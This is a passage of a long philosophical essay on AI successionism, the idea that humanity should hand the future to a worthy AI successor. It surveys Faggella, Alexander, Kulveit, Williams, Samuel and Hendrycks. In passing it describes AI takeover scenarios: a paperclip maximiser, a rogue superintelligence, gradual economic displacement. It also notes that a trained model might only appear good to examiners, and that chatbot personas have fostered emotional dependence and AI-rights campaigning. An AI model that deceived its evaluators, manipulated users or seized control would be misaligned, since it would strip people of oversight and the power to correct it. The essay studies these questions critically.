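More laboratory work may not settle the matter, because the parties disagree about which facts are relevant. To judge whether a machine is conscious, a functionalist would ask how it processes information, Seth whether it is alive, and Michael Edward Johnson what its chips are doing physically. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and seventeen colleagues checked AI systems against a list of features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They thought no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. They had adopted functionalism as a working assumption, so a machine with every feature on their list would not convince Seth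 that it was conscious.

People may have to act before anyone resolves this. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, write that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient. If they were, their interests might outweigh human ones, especially if there were very many of them. People who wrongly judged AI systems to be sentient could then sacrifice human lives for machines that feel nothing.

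Even a perfect test for consciousness would not measure how good a machine's life was. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a shared human-AI future, adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose eight billion people each have 100 units of happiness, and a hundred trillion AIs each have a hundredth of a unit. The people's total is 800 billion units and the AIs' is a trillion, so anyone who only adds up happiness should prefer the barely happy AIs. *Eigenism* tries to block this result with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member adds to a group, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join. Billions of interchangeable agents would each add very little. Faggella needs this measure less because he wants a greater range of value as well as a greater amount, but even after a positive test for consciousness, he would still have to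 find out what kind of lives the machines had.

A successor would become harder to recognise as worthy the further it developed. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that as civilisations depart from ordinary humanity, we become less able to judge whether what happens in them is good, until our ethics no longer applies. He asks what murder would mean for a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. Outside observers might be unable to tell the endlessly inventive mind that Faggella wants from one that was slowly going mad.

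### Getting the wrong machine

*Should The Future Be Human?* (January 2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, tells two stories about machines taking over. In the optimistic one, AIs resemble people but are smarter. They live peacefully beside humans for a while, some people merge with them, and the AIs and cyborgs set off to settle the galaxy. Other humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer sex robots to real relationships. The new civilisation has art, philosophy and political squabbles, and remembers humans fondly. In the pessimistic story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy, including every record of human history, into paperclips. It feels nothing, and it does science only when that helps it make more paperclips.

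Alexander expected something in between, and listed traits that people who welcome replacement may be taking for granted in AIs. Perhaps only a few of the useful ways to process information involve consciousness. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. AIs might not be separate individuals, since a million copies of one model could behave more like a hive than a nation. Almost any goal would give a machine a reason to study physics, but few would give it a reason to make music, and intensive training for one purpose might remove all other interests.

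He was most confident that people would not merge with AI by default. He pointed out that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but that doing so is a terrible idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster and a program playing together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If that pattern holds for thinking in general, those who hope to join the successor, including Faggella, might add nothing to it.

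Alexander concluded that the AIs he would be comfortable leaving the future to "won't appear by default". He argued that making a successor people can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they can trust with humanity's fate.

A worthy successor seems to need better alignment than a merely useful machine does. Suppose a company wants a curious and gentle heir, and rewards a model whenever examiners find it curious and gentle. Training might produce those qualities, or it might produce a model that merely impresses examiners, who would be gone after the handover. Engineers who can't reliably give an AI the goals they choose can't reliably give it curiosity or a love of music either. The owners of a faulty tool may also notice the fault in time to switch it off, whereas an heir has to stay good through every change it makes to itself, with nobody able to correct it.

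Faggella agrees with much of this and has long warned that a race to AGI would not automatically produce a good heir. But he also wants the heir to find new goals, so its makers would have to shape its character enough to trust it while leaving it free to develop. Nobody has shown how to do both.

People might also never apply the standard at all. *Eigenism* warns that people could be replaced without open violence if they stand by while economic forces erode their influence. For example, one bank might let an AI choose its investments and earn more, leading its rivals to do the same. Ministries, newspapers and armies might follow for similar reasons. After thirty years, AI systems might make nearly every important decision because they were cheaper, without any of the organisations using them ever having asked whether they were conscious.

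Alexander felt some resistance to being replaced, even by an AI with every trait on his list. He imagined a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. If we could stop them with a computer virus, he thought, even Larry Page would want us to use it. He compared calling this speciesist to calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. Alexander, who returned to the subject in 2026, puts the rights to life, liberty and property first and would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

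The example shows that a magnificent newcomer has no right to kill us. It is less relevant to succession without force. If the aliens asked permission, settled in the Sahara and gradually outnumbered us because they liked having children more than we did, many people would feel uneasy, but fewer would use the virus. Faggella hopes for a succession closer to this.

### Successors as insurance

Andrea Lavazza, of the University of Pavia, and Murilo Vilaça, of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, want artificial successors ready in case humanity dies out. They argued in *Philosophy & Technology* in February 2024 that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should try to survive. But they thought that if climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, robots could save part of what would otherwise vanish.

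Lavazza and Vilaça took their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The mother of a seriously ill girl, Josie, commissions a perfect likeness of her so that the robot Klara can take Josie's place if she dies. Real robots might also observe living people and reproduce their voices, knowledge, tastes and attachments. Nobody could build billions of them, so someone would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested leaving this to a machine-learning algorithm, which they hoped would weigh all the relevant data without bias. But its designers would first have to decide what makes one person more deserving of a place than another, such as whether artistic talent should count for more than a cheerful temperament, because data about people can't settle that.

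The robots would probably not be conscious, at least not as we are. Lavazza and Vilaça thought they would still have some value, because they could act well towards one another. The robots might also restart life from its chemical ingredients, or speed up evolution until beings like us appeared again. Faggella insists on consciousness, so he would presumably value such robots only for their potential to bring back conscious beings.

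Alexandre Erler replied in the same journal with *AI Successors Worth Creating?* He asked how many of us would accept extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we spent them finishing a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. He suspected that few would. He also doubted that a world of unconscious robots would be worth much effort to create, and thought the money needed to create it might do more good if spent on preventing extinction.

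Erler also argued that a rogue superintelligent AI could plausibly interfere with the plan, because the successors would need computing power that the rogue AI could use. Lavazza and Vilaça had foreseen this and suggested that a network of successors, if ready in time, might stop it. Erler answered that a network able to protect itself from such an AI could presumably protect humans too, in which case humans would not need successors.

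Lavazza and Vilaça also answered that the rogue AI might be a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it. They compared it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had both good and bad descendants. Erler found this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the AI is a powerful tool, probably unconscious, that pursues a goal people gave it in a way they never intended, such as infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody designed it to have any of the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir.

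Erler is persuasive that artificial successors are poor insurance against disasters that AI causes, because a hostile AI could destroy them too. They might work as insurance against a deadly virus, which would leave the computers running.

*That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024), a reply from that April, argues that people could try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. It adds that an AI built to save humanity could go wrong too, by making a threat worse. That is true, but it mainly shows that both plans depend on solving alignment. The reply also suggests hybrid successors that combine computers with brain organoids, which are small lab-grown models of the brain. Faggella has similarly suggested connecting machines to human neurons. Living tissue might resolve some of Seth's doubts, but it would raise a new one,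 because the tissue might have feelings but no part in the decisions, which the chips would make.

Someone could support this insurance and still reject Faggella's successor, because Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would inherit an Earth that people had already lost. Nobody would have to give anything up to make room for them.

### A decision nobody can reverse

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that once superintelligent systems pursue goals incompatible with human interests, people could never regain control of them. Many researchers dispute how likely that situation is. Handing over to a worthy successor, though, would be permanent almost by definition, because an AI that people could dismiss for bad behaviour would still be working for them.

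A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In this example, a future that humans go on running is worth 1, a future under a conscious successor is worth 5 (a generous assumption in Faggella's favour), and a future under an unconscious successor is worth 0. Engineers have built a machine that they think has a 60 per cent chance of being conscious.

Handing over now has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, three times that of never handing over. Any chance above 20 per cent would make handing over now better than never doing so.

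But people could also wait. Suppose a century of research would produce a perfect test for consciousness, with a 10 per cent chance that some disaster destroys everything first. People would hand over the future if the machine passed the test and keep it if the machine failed. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) = 3.06, slightly more than handing over at once. If engineers also learned from the research how to replace a failed machine with a conscious one, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

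| Chance that the machine is conscious | Hand over now | Wait for a test | Wait for a test and a way to build a conscious machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.62 | 4.50 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 3.06 | 4.50 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 4.32 | 4.50 |

Handing over now beats waiting for a test if the chance exceeds about 64 per cent, but beats waiting for the better research only if it exceeds 90 per cent. If the decision were reversible, people could hand over immediately and take back control if the machine later failed the test. At a 60 per cent chance, that would be worth about 3.4, more than waiting for a test, so people would lose most of their reason to wait for one.

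Someone who values a conscious successor at 1,000 rather than 5 should hand over now instead of waiting for a test alone, even if the chance of getting one is only 1 per cent. The test would save only a human future worth 1, while the century of delay would put something worth 1,000 at risk. But the successor's value doesn't affect the comparison with better research. Handing over now still requires a 90 per cent chance of success, because both choices aim for an equally valuable successor. A higher value is therefore a reason to hurry only for those who doubt that research could produce a more reliable successor.

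Faggella would probably say that the calculation overvalues the human future. He dismisses the hope that people will stay in charge for ever as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". If the human future is worth only a tenth as much because it will soon end, a chance of a little over 15 per cent is enough to make handing over better than waiting for a test. Again, this makes no difference to the comparison with the better research. The calculation also favours the successor by leaving out the possibility of a conscious machine that is cruel or lives in agony, either of which could be much worse than nothing.

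### Giving up the power to choose

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) treats successionism as one way humanity might lose control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas most writers on the subject mean control of an AI. On the paper's definition, people can lose control even if no machine gains it, and AI far below superintelligence could be enough to cause the loss.

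Chin and colleagues fear that an ideology might persuade humanity to let AIs set its goals. They cite Faggella's 2023 essay as one of the more nuanced versions, which opposes human torment and destruction but is open to replacing humanity as we know it. Their more extreme example is Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI.

A handover can be a loss of control even if people choose it freely, just as voters can freely abolish elections and find a year later that they can't change their minds. Chin and colleagues count the power to reset goals as part of control, so by their definition a permanent handover would end human control even if everyone had been glad to make it. This exposes a weakness in Faggella's "gladly", which describes how people feel when they hand over the future, not how they would feel afterwards.

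Chin and colleagues recommend that humanity change its goals slowly enough to see whether the new ones benefit people. They point to the third-century Plague of Cyprian, when Christians nursed the sick while pagans abandoned them. Romans saw that more people survived under Christian ideals, and the religion grew. Those Romans could watch their neighbours try the new way of life before adopting it, which nobody could do with a successor to the whole species. An AI might govern a town for a ten-year trial, but if people could still switch it off, a good record would be weak evidence of what it would do when they couldn't. Faggella also wants to go slowly for now, but would find it harder to accept that the new goals must benefit humanity.

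### Why the idea might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that such an ideology could win many converts because it relieves distress. Many people who work on AI believe that it might end humanity, that they are helping to build it, and that they are good people. Holding these beliefs together causes a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Kulveit's explanation also included sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, fear of being on the wrong side of history, and a habit of assuming that new technology makes life better.

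Kulveit argued that stories in which AI nobly or inevitably takes humanity's place will spread whether or not they are true, because they ease all these tensions and cast the people building AI as heroes. People assemble these stories from ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for humans, the moral prestige of campaigns against racism, and Moravec's image of machines as children. As an example of contempt, he quoted a tweet by Faggella: "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life".

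Explaining why people believe in successionism can't show that it is false, and Kulveit, who believes it is false, said he was mostly leaving that question aside. A woman waiting for a biopsy result may believe that her lump is harmless because she can't bear the alternative. Most such lumps are harmless, so she may be right, but only the biopsy can settle it. If AI researchers would come to welcome replacement whether or not there were good reasons for it, then the fact that some of them do isn't evidence that such reasons exist. But Faggella's argument about horseshoe crabs and undiscovered value still has to be judged on its reasoning, whatever led him to it.

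The psychological explanation fits some people better than others. It fits the laboratory researcher in New York who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in AI trained on human text. Faggella fits it badly, because he doesn't build AI and tells those who do that they will probably produce an unworthy heir, which is unlikely to ease their consciences. Kulveit also complained that successionists often avoid asking what would make an AI morally valuable, but Faggella has built an interview series around that question. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AGI development. A survey could test this by comparing laboratory staff with people who know as much about AI but work elsewhere.

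One commenter objected that almost the same essay could be written about AI safety, since people who fear AI can also see themselves as heroes. The commenter also thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom, and that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it "almost no matter what the ideology is". If so, the method is a poor way to tell which ideologies deserve to be weakened.

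In his appendix, Kulveit gave some ordinary arguments, beginning with the claim that people are nowhere near the limits of how wise they could become, individually or together, and should improve themselves before they consider giving the future away. He also warned against confusing persuasion with moral progress. Some ChatGPT personas had already led users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, and later systems will be better at this, so there is good reason to distrust any gladness an AI has helped to produce. Finally, he accused successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, then acting as if they had defended whichever succession is coming. The charge is fair against people who would welcome any AI, but Faggella rejects most possible heirs.

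### The forest and the superforest

A later essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, deals more directly with Faggella's ideas. It distinguishes the view that AIs should steer the future from the view that a universe where only AIs had experiences could be as good as ours or better. The essayist considers some limited forms of AI government reasonable but rejects the idea that humans should stop choosing and judging altogether.

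He compares successionists to a stranger who interrupts a walk in the woods to offer a "forestier" forest of plastic plants and drones. Whatever the walker says they love about real trees, the stranger promises more of it. He thinks people make the same mistake when they reduce everything they care about to one quantity. By one mathematical measure, complexity is highest in random noise, and entropy is highest in a dispersed cloud of gas, so nobody should want to maximise either. He accuses Faggella of escaping the problem by inventing a word, "potentia", that is too vague to produce such absurd results. Faggella actually took the word from Spinoza, but the complaint about vagueness is reasonable, since more *potentia* could include a greater talent for cruelty.

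One commenter replied that the essayist had misread Faggella and could not have stated Faggella's view in a way its supporters would recognise. The commenter offered a personal interpretation, in which the Worthy Successor series questions whether humans need to be in charge but doesn't assume that AIs will take their place. On this reading, *potentia* means life becoming more complex while respecting people's individuality, rather than a quantity to maximise. The commenter wants humanity to reflect for a long time before choosing.

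It describes the interviews better than it describes Faggella's own view. Guests such as Carlsmith and Shear imagined futures that humans share, and Faggella gave them plenty of opportunity to do so. But Faggella himself expects people to fade out, and neither of his two traits requires respect for human individuality. The essayist is therefore more accurate about where Faggella thinks the future should go.

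Another commenter took the side of the visitor in the woods. Loggers have already replaced nearly all the old forests of the eastern United States with poorer ones, the commenter argued, and we could imagine a replacement much better than plastic. This commenter's superforest would have trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, and bears that never attacked anyone. The example is a good argument that an improved forest need not be a fake. But the commenter would not replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value too. People could also plant it in one valley first to see how it did, though they can't test a permanent successor to humanity that way.

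The essayist recommends "a certain territoriality" as an antidote to successionism. He argues that people may protect their own lives and descendants without proving that the universe is better for it. The same commenter answered that the founders of AI companies could then ignore the essayist's arguments and protect their businesses, and that an AI could claim the galaxy. That would follow if the permission had no limits. But a woman can refuse to give up her house without proving that she makes the best use of it, and this doesn't entitle her to take the house next door.

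## The humanist objection: valuable to whom?

A homeowner can keep her house without proving that she makes the best use of it, and perhaps humanity can keep the future on the same terms. Faggella thinks that a good enough successor would have the stronger claim. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who reported on the New York symposium, disputed this in Vox in May 2026. Her objection is about what people owe the universe, so it would apply even to a machine that everyone knew to be conscious, kind and endlessly inventive.

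### A goal for the universe

Samuel argues that successionists make three assumptions:

- The universe has a goal.
- People can tell what the goal is.
- The trait that sets humans apart gives them a duty to serve it.

Someone who made all three might say that the universe is moving towards greater intelligence, that its history shows this, and that humans, as the most intelligent animals so far, must build something more intelligent.

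Faggella's axiological cosmism doesn't depend on the universe having a goal, because it is a view about what people should aim at. A doctor can likewise believe that nothing matters more than relieving pain without believing that the world is trying to relieve it. Faggella does take from Spinoza the idea that each thing strives to persist, but Spinoza denied that nature as a whole acts for the sake of ends. The assumption that the universe has a goal fits Sutton better, since he sees a sequence from dust to designed things and asks people to take the universe's point of view. But even he could drop that assumption and say only that the next stage will be magnificent.

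Faggella does need a weaker form of the claim that people can discern the goal. He can't say what the undiscovered goods are, but he claims to know that they lie in the direction of greater minds. His evidence is the step from horseshoe crabs to humans, which looks like progress partly because we put ourselves at the end of it. Both lineages have been evolving for equally long since their last common ancestor, and we could just as well draw the evolutionary tree with beetles at the top.

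The assumption about a distinctive trait resembles Aristotle's argument that a good human life consists in using reason well, because reason sets humans apart. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected in an early book that making fire and killing things for fun also set humans apart, and nobody thinks we should do those things as much as possible. Faggella can avoid this objection. He wants people to create an heir because its existence would be so good, and their special ability explains only why the job falls to them. If a child is drowning and only one person on the beach can swim, she ought to go in because the child will die otherwise, not because swimming is her distinctive trait.

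But the drowning child already exists and will die if nobody helps, whereas nobody is deprived of anything if a successor is never built. Faggella therefore has to say that undiscovered goods are worth bringing about even though no existing being is worse off without them. Some philosophers accept this, and some people have children partly for this sort of reason. This claim is much more ordinary than the claim that the universe has a goal, and Samuel's argument does not refute it.

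In an interview on The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, Samuel and the host, Sean Illing, discussed how successionism borrows from religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Borrowing from religion is not a flaw by itself, since the movement to abolish slavery did it too. It would be a flaw if successionists had kept a conclusion that makes sense only if God exists. Williams thought that people who call favouring humans a prejudice had done this.

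### Williams on the human prejudice

Williams gave his lecture *The Human Prejudice* at Princeton in 2002, the year before he died. He began with the Renaissance, when writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated human beings as the finest things in creation and Luther thought them hideously fallen. Both assumed that humans mattered to the universe, because God was watching. Few people now believe that humanity has any special importance to the universe. Some, like Bertrand Russell, have concluded that we hardly matter to it, and have felt small or absurd as a result.

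Williams thought this conclusion kept the mistake it was meant to correct. Someone who says that humans have very little cosmic importance still assumes a cosmic scale on which humans rank low. If there is no such scale, humans can't rank high or low on it. He liked the mathematician Frank Ramsey's remark that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

Faggella's New York speech is open to the same criticism. When he contrasted loyalty to 23 chromosomes with "the cosmic questions", he invited the audience to see humanity as insignificant. But significance has to be judged by someone, and a galaxy can't judge it. The successor might be able to, but we would need some reason to adopt its judgment in place of our own.

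Williams argues that people who put humans first need not mean that humans are more important in absolute terms, only that they are "more important to us". Similarly, a father can care more about his daughter's drawings than about Rembrandt's without claiming that hers are better. Grau, a philosopher who defends Williams, notes that Williams had already written in an earlier book that "humanism" was a more revealing name for speciesism, and that it was not a prejudice.

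The obvious reply is that racists also favour their own. Williams answered that hardly any racist thought "he's black" was a reason in itself. When asked for a justification, racists claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, a false claim that protected the system they benefited from. People who hear that there are human beings in a burning building send help for that reason alone. They don't rely on a false justification, and they would send the same help if they learned that nobody inside could read.

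Peter Singer, whom Faggella interviewed in his series, holds that killing a person is worse than killing most animals because persons are self-aware and rational, and he would apply these tests to each individual. Williams asked why those properties should be a better standard than being human. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. To say instead that the world is simply better for containing them is to rely on the cosmic scale again.

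The question is just as awkward for Faggella's two traits. He has a fair answer for consciousness, since pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not anyone else cares. The question is harder to answer for autopoiesis. Suppose a seventy-year-old gardener has stopped developing new powers and likes her life as it is. She has no complaint, and it's unclear who is entitled to make one for her.

Faggella's best response is to stop appealing to a cosmic scale of value and speak for himself. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of philosophy teaching notes on the lecture, observes that someone who denies that humans are more important also judges from a human point of view. Faggella is a human who cares more about the growth of value than about the survival of his species, and Williams can't show that this is confused. But if Faggella defends his view this way, he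 can't call people parochial for wanting their grandchildren to inherit the Earth, because their preference would have the same standing as his.

### The view from nowhere in particular

Sutton's phrase "the point of view of the universe" has played a large part in this dispute. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer, in attacking speciesism in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, quoted Sidgwick's sentence containing the phrase. So when Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist, he was using a word made famous by a book that appealed to that point of view.

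Williams criticised Sidgwick at length in *The point of view of the universe*, an essay reprinted in 2009. He thought that anyone who justified morality from that point of view had to separate the justification from the loyalties and habits that make her the person she is. For example, she would have to love her husband at one time and at another ask whether loving him was valuable from the universe's point of view.

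In the Princeton lecture, Williams tried to imagine the universe's point of view. Some utilitarians picture an ideal observer who knows about all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams asked what it would be like to take on every creature's pain, even for a few seconds. He thought it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide them would destroy the planet if they could.

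The picture is powerful but lopsided, because he considered only an observer who wants to reduce suffering. An observer who also felt every creature's pleasure might want to keep the planet. The argument therefore counts much more against Pearce, who ranks outcomes by suffering first, than against Faggella, who wants new goods. He also confused what we can bear to feel with what matters. A nurse on a children's ward could not work if she felt all her patients' pain as her own, but all of that pain still matters.

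Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, gives humanists another argument, that morality is rooted in a particular form of life. Humans are born helpless, depend on one another, get hurt and die. Courage makes sense among beings who can lose something, and forgiveness among beings who can't undo what they did. A mind that could restore itself from a backup and erase its memories of a quarrel might have little use for either. It might develop its own ethics, but nobody could call it morally better than us without saying whose morality they were applying.

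This is a problem for Faggella's hope that the successor will find higher goods. If goodness gets its sense from a form of life, "higher" may have no meaning between two forms of life that share almost nothing. Vallor's view can't hold in every case, though, because we already make some moral judgements about lives very different from ours. We can tell that a dog whose owner plays with it has a better life than one on a short chain. We might make similar judgements about machines if they had something like pain or boredom. But we couldn't make such comparisons about the incomprehensible goods on which Faggella relies most.

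Humanists sometimes also explain their opponents' views by their circumstances. The humanist interviewed in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026) blames loneliness, exhaustion and the decline of local networks of care, which have left people with little faith in one another. On this account, contempt for humanity presents itself as enlightenment but is a symptom of a sick society. Kulveit instead blamed the guilt and dread of people who build AI. The two explanations would call for different remedies. If loneliness is the cause, improving neighbourhoods might help more than refining the arguments against these views.

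### Ranking minds and ranking people

Samuel also asked Sutton, who advises people not to resist the rise of AI, whether less intelligent groups should accept being displaced by more intelligent ones.

Sutton's argument does not commit him to saying yes. In the four steps he gave Patel, he predicts who will hold power, and someone can predict that the stronger army will win without thinking it should. He also believes that change should be voluntary. By that principle, almost every case in which one people has driven another off its land was wrong, whatever either side's abilities.

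Sutton's argument has a problem when he asks people to welcome succession. Conquerors were wrong to think they were more intelligent than the people they conquered, as he might point out, but even if they had scored higher on a fair test, they would have had no right to the land. Greater intelligence therefore does not justify displacement, so Sutton needs another justification. Consent would be one, but he expects succession with or without it.

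Samuel also charges that ranking beings in this way leads to eugenics. Eugenicists ranked people by their supposed quality and tried to decide who should have children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many because officials had labelled them "feeble-minded". Neither Faggella nor Sutton proposes such measures, but Samuel argues that they have accepted the principle behind them, that a being with greater powers has a greater claim to the future.

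Faggella's traits make this hard to dismiss. A man with advanced dementia has largely lost the capacity to develop new powers, and a child with a severe intellectual disability may never gain much of it. If that capacity gives a successor a greater claim than ours, it seems to give most people a greater claim than theirs. Faggella could say that everyone above some threshold counts equally, but if the threshold is low enough to include every human, the successor has no better claim than we do. He needs a second threshold, above all humans but below the successor, and a reason for putting it there other than that it produces the right answer.

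Faggella could also reply that he can rank minds by their fitness to steer the future without ranking their right to live, just as a hospital chooses surgeons by ability without supposing that their lives are worth more than its patients' lives. This would answer most of the objection, and it fits his hope that humanity will fade gently. But a hospital chooses good surgeons for its patients' sake and can dismiss a bad one, whereas the successor he describes would steer for the sake of value in general and nobody could dismiss it.

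### Limits to loyalty

Once AIs can suffer, humans can't dismiss their interests just because they aren't human. Williams would have agreed. He thought that concern for animals was part of being humane, and that critics of speciesism often have a point about how people treat them. But he also thought that because animals can't argue with us or ask us to justify ourselves, the only moral question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. If intelligent aliens arrived, he said, anyone who thought this was still the only question would have badly underestimated the problem. A conscious AI that could argue would be in the same position as the aliens, so its owner couldn't use Williams's lecture to justify ignoring what the AI says.

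Williams's aliens also show how far he would take loyalty to one's species. In one of his stories they are benevolent, reasonable and long experienced in running peaceful societies. They have found that too much self-assertion by a species causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and, as far as necessary, our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist under slogans such as "Defend humanity". Williams argued that the resisters are appealing to species loyalty, and that we already understand this as an ethical appeal. We rarely put it into words because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal for its own side.

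Williams then imagined a worse case, in which the aliens, still fair-minded and far-sighted, decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who had renounced every human prejudice could not rule out that his reluctance to agree was just another prejudice. Williams said that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Faggella's successor could replace the aliens in Williams's thought experiment with little change. But ending the argument with his question is troubling, because people have asked it before many massacres. Williams acknowledged that people may rightly distrust the coercive rhetoric, lies and violence that often accompany group loyalty, but he did not say how to tell good loyalties from bad ones. The teaching notes press this point, and suggest that partiality may always need a justification because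 it departs from equal treatment. They also doubt that being human settles as much as he claimed, on the grounds that rescuers would do less for someone in a permanent vegetative state.

*A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau's defence of the lecture, takes up similar complaints from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu thinks that Williams underestimated how much speciesism resembles racism, ignored how arbitrary it is to care about species membership, and relied on a disputed theory, internalism about reasons. Internalists hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something she already cares about. On that theory, people who care nothing for undiscovered value have no reason to step aside for it, and Faggella could only hope to change what they care about. If internalism is false, they might have a reason to step aside even if they don't care about such value.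 Much of the argument between Faggella and his humanist critics therefore depends on whether internalism is true.

We can limit loyalty without settling that question. Most people think a mother may feed her own children before a neighbour's, but may not take a kidney from the neighbour's child to save hers. Her loyalty lets her give her children some priority when she helps, but gives her very little permission to harm others for their sake. On this principle, people could refuse to create a successor, because refusing harms nobody who exists. They could not build a million conscious machines and then work them in misery, or delete them when they became inconvenient. They could still defend themselves against Williams's aliens, however wise the aliens were. Williams suggested that if two species were too different to share a life, they might do best to agree to keep their distance and not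 attack each other.

Defenders of succession can give a better reply by pointing to what people already do for a future they won't see. Masons worked on cathedrals that their grandchildren would finish, and people with no children leave money to protect forests. This can look puzzling if we care only about what is valuable to us. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how we would feel if we knew everyone would die thirty days after our own peaceful deaths. He thought much of what we do would come to seem pointless, which suggests that we rely on the future more than we notice.

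A humanist can accept all this, since those we rely on are other people. Faggella needs to know whether a machine civilisation would serve as well. That probably depends on the work. A woman who studies how to make buildings safe in earthquakes would find no comfort in heirs without bodies, while a mathematician might be delighted that something would go on to prove the theorems he could not. So people do care about some things that a successor could continue. This gives them a reason to be glad of an heir if humanity is ending anyway, but much less reason to bring about that end.

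Kulveit thinks any such plan would also lack legitimacy. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. Faggella's requirement that people accept a successor "gladly" seems to rule out both. But if Kulveit is right about what most people want, that requirement can't be met until they change their minds.

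### Room for many minds

Samuel's alternative is a pluralist humanism that would accommodate many kinds of mind but recognise no duty to create them. A conscious AI's interests would count if one existed, but it would not be wrong never to build one. Many people already think this way about children. A couple who decide against a fourth child wrong no one, but if they have her, the fact that they didn't have to doesn't excuse neglecting her.

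This pluralist view avoids the cruelty of ignoring a suffering machine and the strangeness of owing something to one that doesn't exist. It's harder to see how it would work once creating minds became easy. A couple can raise only so many children, but a company could copy a conscious program ten billion times over a weekend. If each copy had a vote or a claim to electricity, the company would have changed who governs without asking anyone. A pluralist would have to restrict who may create minds and how many, and justify limiting future minds by the needs of those already here.

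Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier warned that natural selection would favour selfish AIs, offers a theory in *Eigenism* that could supply the justification. He argues that rational concern comes in degrees. An agent judges an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing, *w*, by how closely that being is connected to the agent's own identity, *c*, and adding up the results. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks wants something in between, with high values for one's children and friends and low ones for strangers.

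He measures connection by shared information, such as memories, values and projects. When several beings carry the same piece of information, they divide the credit for it. A community can make the same calculation with its own laws, history and relationships as the pattern.

A hypothetical town of 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 100, shows what this does to the case for replacement. The town's pattern is made up of 100 units of information. Each person carries 0.8 units that nobody else has, and all of them share the remaining 20. Each person therefore gets credit for 0.8 + 20/100 = 1 unit, a connectedness of 1 per cent. Then 900 AIs arrive that know only the 20 shared units.

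| Who is there | Total wellbeing | Connected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 people and 900 AIs with a wellbeing of 1 each | 10,900 | 82.18 |
| Only the 900 AIs, with a wellbeing of 1 each | 900 | 0.2 |
| Only the 900 AIs, with a wellbeing of 1,000 each | 900,000 | 200 |

A utilitarian should welcome the addition of the barely happy AIs. By Hendrycks's measure, adding them makes things worse, and no number of them could replace the town. But the score falls only because the townspeople must now share credit for what everyone knows, though none of them is less happy. By the same reasoning, a town would lose value by teaching its language to refugees, which is hard to believe.

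The last row is a greater problem. Hendrycks's formula limits the gain from a larger population but not the gain from more intense happiness, so AIs ten times as happy as people score twice as much as the town they replaced. He would say that alien minds would carry far less than a fifth of our pattern. If they carried only a thousandth of it, they would need to be more than a thousand times as happy as people to outscore the town. But he imagines a machine whose euphoria is thousands of times more intense than anything humans can feel, and Faggella hopes for goods beyond our imagination. Hendrycks therefore has a stronger argument against a planet of barely contented machines, which Faggella doesn't want either, than against a magnificent one.

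Hendrycks and Faggella differ more deeply over novelty. Hendrycks's formula penalises sameness, so he, like Faggella, would object to a world of identical, satisfied people. But he gives credit only for information that belongs to the existing pattern, while Faggella most wants things that no existing pattern contains.

Hendrycks makes a better argument that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for that euphoric machine. Even if the machine would enjoy the money more, the mayor holds office on behalf of the city and would be betraying it. The same goes for a president or a company director who gives the future to a greater mind, even if that mind deserves it more.

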